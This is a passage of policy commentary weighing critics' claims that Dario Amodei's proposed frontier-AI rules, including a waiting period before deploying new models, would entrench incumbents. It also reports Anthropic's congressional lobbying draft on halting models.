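The main reply is that the proposed rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would not apply to a small start-up. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Both positions could be expensive for Anthropic.

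Whether the rules favour incumbents depends on what they require. Audits, secure computing and legal work cost roughly the same for a rich developer as for a poorer one, so they are a heavier burden on a challenger that has just reached the frontier. Tech Trenches makes this point about a company that has raised $81 billion. It also applies the point to the waiting period, but less convincingly, because a waiting period tends to erode a lead, at least until the challenger reaches the frontier and has to wait as well. Suppose the leader needs six months for each new model and must then wait up to 90 days before using it to build the next. A challenger too far behind to be covered by the rule can keep working at full speed and gain up to three months on the leader each time.

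Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious concern about any regulator with such power, but it applies equally to rules that hurt incumbents.

The best evidence for the charge comes from Anthropic's lobbying. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, as Politico reported on 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although an Anthropic policy lead said two days later that the company would revise that language. The November essay proposes much stricter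 rules, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee for the waiting period, the proposal most likely to make Anthropic lose its lead.
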